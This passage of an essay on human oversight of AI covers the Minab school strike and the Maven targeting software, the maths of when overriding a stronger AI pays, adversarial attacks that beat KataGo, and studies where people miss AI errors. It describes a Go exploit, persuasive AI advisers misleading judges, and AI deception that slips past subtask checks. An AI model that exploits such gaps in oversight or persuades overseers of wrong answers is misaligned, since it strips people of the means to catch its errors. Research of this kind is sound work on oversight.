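- Old target data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. This was a preliminary finding.
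- A correction that went nowhere. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database.
- Missed checks. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It remains unclear whether anyone started an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.
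- Fewer staff. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.
- Reliance on software. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not.

The last finding, and the claim that nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the site, come from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises the investigation. Its headline is misleading because the officials described several failures, and the one about AI was that people relied on it too much.

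The database still recorded the building's former function after it had become a school. Nothing in these findings suggests that an image-recognition model labelled the school a military building. A more accurate model would have prevented the strike only if someone had used it to compare current images with the old record. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined in March to comment on whether AI had played a part, so a model error may still have contributed.

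In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials blame people rather than AI. The article explains that reviewers who had only the outdated information and did not compare newer satellite photographs with older ones had little reason to doubt the target. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, they could have rechecked all the information they had and found it consistent.

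But the choice between people and AI is too simple if staff expected the software to do part of the checking. That would be an omission error, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Some users may therefore have relied on a safeguard that Palantir did not think it had promised.

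Palantir later added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as evidence that the earlier version had a gap. The earlier version did lack a useful check, but that doesn't mean its existing functions failed.

Human judgment could catch this error. In terms of the catch-rate formula, the 2019 analyst noticed the problem and judged it correctly almost seven years before the strike, but the correction never reached the people who could act on it. Linking two databases might have helped more than having another person approve the target.

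### Speed and the time left for checking

The military justifies Maven first by pointing to the footage that analysts never had time to watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Maven, said that before such software his people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In May the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress that the Maven team had built tools to "amplify human judgment" (Stanley, 2026).

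In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of strikes on Iran, the US hit over 1,000 targets with Maven's help, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before.

Commanders could spend the time this saves on checking each target more carefully or on striking more targets. If 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in one day and worked all 24 hours, they would have less than 29 minutes of one person's time per target. Central Command probably had more staff and had prepared many targets earlier, so its figure could be much higher. But half an hour might be enough to compare two satellite photographs, and the reported findings suggest that nobody did this for the school.

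Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that the military currently uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Other former officials said the AI largely worked as programmed, but people may have been unable to keep up. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

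ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may let an operator stop an obvious mistake, but it would not have helped at Minab, where the error had been in the database for years. ARI also proposes that developers document their training data and known failures before the Pentagon buys a system. That documentation would show analysts in a new theatre how little of the training data came from there, but not how old the target record was.

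## Overriding a system that knows more than its overseer

Extra time for checking helps only if the overseer can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is hard when the AI is usually more accurate than the overseer. A surprising output may be an error or an insight the overseer has missed, and in either case the overseer at first sees only that the AI's answer differs from their own.

### When overriding pays

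Suppose a person and an AI system answer yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The person is right 90% of the time. The AI is right 99% of the time on familiar cases and 60% on unfamiliar ones.

When the AI and its overseer disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. In 1,000 familiar cases, only the AI is right in 99 (0.99 × 0.1 × 1,000) and only the overseer is right in 9 (0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000). The AI is therefore right in about 92% of these disagreements. In 1,000 unfamiliar cases, the numbers are 60 and 360, so the AI is right in only about 14% of disagreements.

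An overseer who knew which kind of case they had would follow the AI on familiar cases and override it on unfamiliar ones. Usually they have to guess. Let q be the chance that a case is unfamiliar, before the overseer takes the disagreement into account. Overriding pays if

q × 0.36 + (1 − q) × 0.009 > q × 0.06 + (1 − q) × 0.099,

which means that q must be above 0.09 / 0.39, or about 23%.

An overseer can easily misuse this threshold, because disagreement is a sign that a case is unfamiliar. The person and the AI disagree on 42% of unfamiliar cases but only 11% of familiar ones. If q is 10%, a disagreement raises the chance that the case is unfamiliar from 10% to 30%. The overseer might compare this 30% with the 23% threshold and override the AI, but the formula already includes the disagreement, so they would be counting it twice. The AI is still right in 68% of these disagreements.

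More generally, let the AI's accuracy be f on familiar cases and u on unfamiliar ones, and let the person's be h_f and h_u. If the AI is better on familiar cases and the person is better on unfamiliar ones, overriding pays when

q > (f − h_f) / [(f − h_f) + (h_u − u)].

Here f − h_f is the AI's lead on familiar cases and h_u − u is the person's lead on unfamiliar ones. The threshold would be the same if their errors overlapped, although the 92% and 14% would change. The table keeps the person at 90% on familiar cases and the AI at 60% on unfamiliar ones:

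| AI on familiar cases | Threshold if the person stays at 90% on unfamiliar cases | If the person falls to 80% | If the person falls to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| 99% | 23% | 31% | 47% |
| 99.9% | 25% | 33% | 50% |

The threshold rises as the AI improves on familiar cases, but only slightly once the AI is nearly perfect. A drop in the person's accuracy under unfamiliar conditions raises it more. If that accuracy fell to 60%, the same as the AI's, overriding would never be worthwhile.

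People may also get worse at familiar cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. If the person's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on all cases, the threshold would rise from 23% to 36%.

An OOD detector can help an overseer estimate q. The detector in the earlier example flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 20% of familiar ones. If 10% of all inputs are unfamiliar, about 35% of flagged inputs are unfamiliar, so an overseer who disagrees with the AI on a flagged input should override it. If only 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar, fewer than 5% of flagged inputs are, and the overseer should follow the AI despite the flag.

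All of these thresholds assume that a wrong override does as much harm as following a wrong AI answer. Suppose instead that following a wrong answer is ten times as bad, perhaps because the AI proposes to fire a missile and overriding it only means waiting. The threshold then drops from 23% to about 0.25%, so the overseer should hold fire after almost any disagreement. If holding fire is also dangerous, as it was for the Patriot crews, the overseer has to work out whether the AI is right.

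### Move 37

The board game Go provides good examples of both insights and errors, because a strange move eventually leads to a win or a loss. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. According to Google DeepMind (2026), which developed AlphaGo, professional commentators initially thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win.

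Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match. Both moves were very good, but an overseer who vetoed any move that no expert would expect would have blocked them both.

*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that seemed wrong at the time but may have been a clever innovation. AlphaGo won the game, but that doesn't necessarily show the move was good, because a strong player can also win after a bad move.

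### Blunders that amateurs could avoid

Six years later, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that superhuman Go programs also make terrible moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they trained an attacking program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo's weaknesses rather than to play good Go. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting but lost to human amateurs.

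In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo missed many chances to save it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply just one move before the capture. An overseer who relied on that estimate would have had no useful warning.

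More computing time helped only partly. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attacker's trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

An overseer might be able to tell KataGo's blunder from AlphaGo's move 37 by asking for a concrete refutation. Someone who thinks KataGo's ring of stones is in danger can count its remaining empty points and show how the opponent will capture it. The commentators who doubted move 37 knew that strong players didn't play there, but that didn't show how Lee could punish the move. This test would favour overriding KataGo and leaving AlphaGo alone. It can fail because a weak player may overlook the reply that defeats their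 refutation, and some bad moves have no short refutation.

Context can also help an overseer decide when to override. The attacker's play was strange enough to lose to amateurs, so an overseer could have suspected unfamiliar conditions before disagreeing with any of KataGo's moves. In ordinary games, an amateur who often overrode KataGo would make it play much worse. The blunders were also very rare without an attacker, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited them since KataGo's release in 2019.

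### Attempts to fix KataGo

If developers could remove such weaknesses, there would be less need for a human to catch them. KataGo's developers tried to do this by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the improved program.

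*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a later version of this defence and two others. The second defence trained the program and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often attackers won. "Search" is the number of positions the defending program examined per move.

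| Defence | Old attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions | Original attacker never won | 91% with a search of 512; another attacker won 56% against a newer version with a search of 65,536 |
| Nine rounds against an attacker | A few per cent | 81% with a search of 512, but 4% with a search of 4,096; another attacker won 42% with a search of 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker won 2.5% with a search of 512 | 78% with a search of 65,536 |

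Stopping a known attack took fairly little effort, but new ones kept working. Most were variations on surrounding a ring of stones, with a different size of ring or different stones inside it. A human player can defend against all of these variations in much the same way. A person who understood the general idea would therefore have remained a useful check on KataGo after each repair, even though KataGo was far stronger overall.

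The defences made attacks harder, especially when the program searched more. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually produce a robust Go program. Their results are from 2024 and cover one family of training methods, so they do not show that current systems in other fields have similar weaknesses.

### When the experts' answers were wrong

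The opposite happened in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and solutions, and the researchers graded the systems on their final numerical answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer.

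GPT-6 Astra, using web search and software tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they rechecked them with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

If the experts had overruled Astra whenever it disagreed with them, they would have replaced several right answers with wrong ones, even though they had written the problems and were about as well qualified as anyone to judge the answers. Their second look worked because they redid the reasoning instead of comparing how confident each side was. Redoing it also took expert time, which an overseer often doesn't have.

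Astra was not always right when it contradicted people, though. Without web search, it failed on three more problems and wrongly rejected two of them as impossible to solve. Someone who had learned from the earlier disputes to trust Astra might have accepted those rejections. If Astra and a specialist had made the same error, it would also have gone unnoticed, because there would have been no disagreement to investigate.

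Whether to trust the expert or the model when they disagree depends heavily on the model. Under the same conditions, the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21 of the problems, respectively. An expert who disagreed with either would usually have been right.

### Do people miss more errors as models improve?

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 language models, up to GPT-4, on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. Early models often gave no usable answer. Larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, gave more right answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers in many cases where earlier models had given no usable answer.

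This can increase the number of errors people miss even if they are just as good at spotting them. Suppose an early model answers 100 hard questions with 20 right answers, 60 non-answers and 20 wrong answers. A later model gives 50 right answers, 5 non-answers and 45 wrong answers. If people miss 40% of the wrong answers in both cases, they miss 8 from the early model and 18 from the later one, even though the later model is much more useful.

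In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the models' answers were right. People often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as hard. Easy sums and many of the anagrams were the only groups of questions on which they rarely did so. Most participants weren't experts, and the models are now old. Newer models that reason at length or use a calculator would make far fewer of these errors, so we can't use these results, which describe a trend up to 2023, to estimate how often people miss errors today.

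More effort does not necessarily solve the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

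Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may become more confident in the conclusion without having checked the step that is wrong.

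The participants got about 74% of answers right, no better than if they had accepted all the AI's answers. Ten other people who did the research without seeing the AI's answers averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others did very badly, and ten people are too few to show that hiding the AI's answers would help in general. But the two high scores suggest that some people can check these questions well without seeing the AI's answers first.

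A larger experiment suggests that people have less to add when the AI is much better than they are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, compared GPT-5-mini with more than 420 online participants on questions that tested knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and detecting deception. On the main test set, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

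The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the right side every time would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The best method Xu and colleagues found, which compared how confident the AI and the people were, reached 69.3%. That is only about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone gave, and the study was far too small to show that such a gain was real. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance.

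Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But nearly all the reliable improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, with no clear gain on those it had got wrong, where an overseer is most needed. The participants were not specialists, and experts would probably have corrected more errors on the technical questions.

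Each of these experiments shows a problem with overseeing a stronger system, but none follows the same overseers as the system improves. Some research that Recchia and colleagues review comes closer. In one set of experiments, an AI adviser tried to persuade judges of an answer that was wrong half of the time. Judges were less accurate with stronger advisers, because those advisers were more persuasive. A review of 106 experiments found that people and AI together typically did better than either alone when the people were more accurate, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

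An earlier, more encouraging study had found that people who consulted a language model did better than either people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found signs that people had answered the factual questions they knew and followed the model on the rest. This strategy is sensible, but it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models learn more.

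This is fairly good evidence that non-experts become less useful judges of a model's answers when the model gets much better than they are. It is weaker evidence about overseers who have information the model lacks, and it doesn't apply to answers that people can check even if they couldn't produce them.

### Checking an answer without being able to find it

It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but if someone suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication is enough to check. Similarly, few people immediately see what the letters "ngiotuq" spell, but anyone can confirm that "quoting" uses all of them, which is probably why Zhou's participants did well on anagrams. When an answer is this easy to check, it doesn't matter how much more the AI knows, or whether the problem is unlike its training data.

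Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The rules are the same for unfamiliar arguments as for routine ones, so a distribution shift does not make the kernel less reliable. A mathematician who is surprised by a theorem can therefore accept it without following the proof.

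Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations for fluid flow, among the problems AI agents have solved. That solution has a formal proof, as does an AI solution of a well-known conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in random networks.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because none are negative. A theorem that uses subtraction may therefore be correct as written but differ from the one a mathematician intended. Reading the statement and its definitions is usually much easier than following the proof, but it requires some understanding of the subject.

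Most decisions that need an overseer can't be checked with anything like a Lean proof. Nobody can write axioms that prove a building is a military target or a patient needs surgery. Even in physics, a correct number may come from a faulty argument, as *PHYRD* (2026), a test of AI on physics research, points out. TheoPhysEval graded only final answers, so its results show that Astra's answers were right, but not that all of Astra's reasoning was valid.

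Partial checks can still catch some errors. On one problem in TheoPhysEval, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a published paper instead of the ones specified in the question. Someone who couldn't solve the problem could have noticed this by comparing the question with the solution. Two weaker models used formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem, which an expert could have spotted without redoing the calculation. An answer that passes checks like these may still be wrong.

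Breaking a task into smaller pieces has a similar limitation. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide questions into an average of about nine subtasks and asked people to help with those where the model was uncertain. This helped with some reading and search questions, but the final answers to the deception questions were all wrong. The subtasks covered the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously, so checking every subtask would not have revealed the deception.

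### Testing what happens

An overseer who can't check an AI's reasoning may be able to check its results, and even a few tests in the new conditions can be informative. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that conditions have become unfamiliar, which would lower the AI's accuracy from 99% to 60%. If the AI gets five out of five new test cases right, the chance that conditions are unfamiliar falls to about 8%, because an AI with 60% accuracy would get all five right only 8% of the time. If it gets ten out of ten right, the chance falls below 1%. Two mistakes in five would make it almost certain that conditions were unfamiliar.

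This calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the ones that follow and that the overseer soon learns the right answers. Both assumptions often hold for a delivery route or a sales forecast, but neither holds for a warning of nuclear attack, where one wrong answer could be catastrophic. If outcomes take years to appear, conditions may change again before the test is finished.

A system can pass many tests and still have a weakness that none of them triggered. KataGo had played an enormous number of practice games, each with a clear winner, without learning to protect its rings. Wang and colleagues found the problem by training a program to look for weaknesses, which suggests that deliberate attacks are a better test of how a system handles unfamiliar conditions than a long record of ordinary success.

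People may also treat a narrow test as if it covered everything. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced software developers supervising AI coding agents assumed code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program. Passing these tests shows only that the code handles the situations somebody thought to include.

### Asking another AI

A second AI can check far more outputs than a person can. Suppose two systems each have 99% accuracy on familiar yes-or-no questions and 60% on unfamiliar ones, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a person with 90% accuracy should decide. If 100 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, the systems will disagree on about 66. If the person decides those cases and the systems' shared answer is accepted in the rest, about 977 answers will be right. Either system alone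 would get 951 right. One system plus a person who overrode it only on unfamiliar cases would get 981, but the person would have to know exactly which cases those were.

If the two systems make exactly the same errors, they never disagree, so the person never sees a case and accuracy stays at 951. Their agreement may also make people too reluctant to intervene. When two independent systems agree but the person disagrees, overriding them helps only if q is above 48%. If the systems share all their errors, the second adds no information and the threshold stays at 23%. An overseer who mistakenly thinks the systems are independent will therefore follow them in some cases where overriding would be better.

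AI systems do share errors in practice. When Wang's team tried their attacker, without further training, against two other superhuman Go programs, it won 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Those rates are low, but the attacker couldn't beat even amateurs by ordinary play. People have used the same trick to beat several other top programs, so a second Go program might well have approved KataGo's blunders. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and the other error-consistency studies found similar overlaps among image models. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* also found that different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, possibly because they had trained on some of the same material.

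Another AI can also help by giving the overseer arguments instead of a verdict. In a separate experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people questioned a language model, and half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers to each question. They were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong. But their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable.

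Advice about what to check was less useful. Some of the freelancers in the 20-minute research task also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but they did no better than those without one. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A stronger model could probably write better questions, but if it had made the original error because of a mistaken belief, it might also fail to suggest the question that would expose the mistake.
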